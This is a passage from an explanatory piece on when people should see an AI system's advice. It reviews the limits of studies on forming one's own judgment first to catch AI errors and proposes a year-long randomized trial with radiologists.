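Delayed advice is the easiest procedure to add to existing software, but it leaves no record, and people can spend the delay doing something else. On-request advice is a poor choice for trainees if they ask for it more and more, as the chess students did.

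None of these studies measured whether making one's own estimate first helps people catch more AI errors in the long run. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, the diagnosis trial took an hour, and the veterinary study used two sets of 20 images. Murphy and Winkler followed forecasters for a whole winter, but had no comparison group and did not test whether the forecasters got better at recognizing bad guidance. Stern's trial lasted a year but measured the accuracy of the combined forecasts, not changes in the forecasters.

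To find out, researchers could randomly assign radiologists to spend a year of ordinary work seeing the software's verdict either before or after recording their own. They could then test everyone on the same mammograms, including many that the software had misread, with and without its verdicts. In the test with verdicts, both groups would need to see them at the same point. Otherwise, any difference between the groups could reflect the order used in the test as well as the year's practice.
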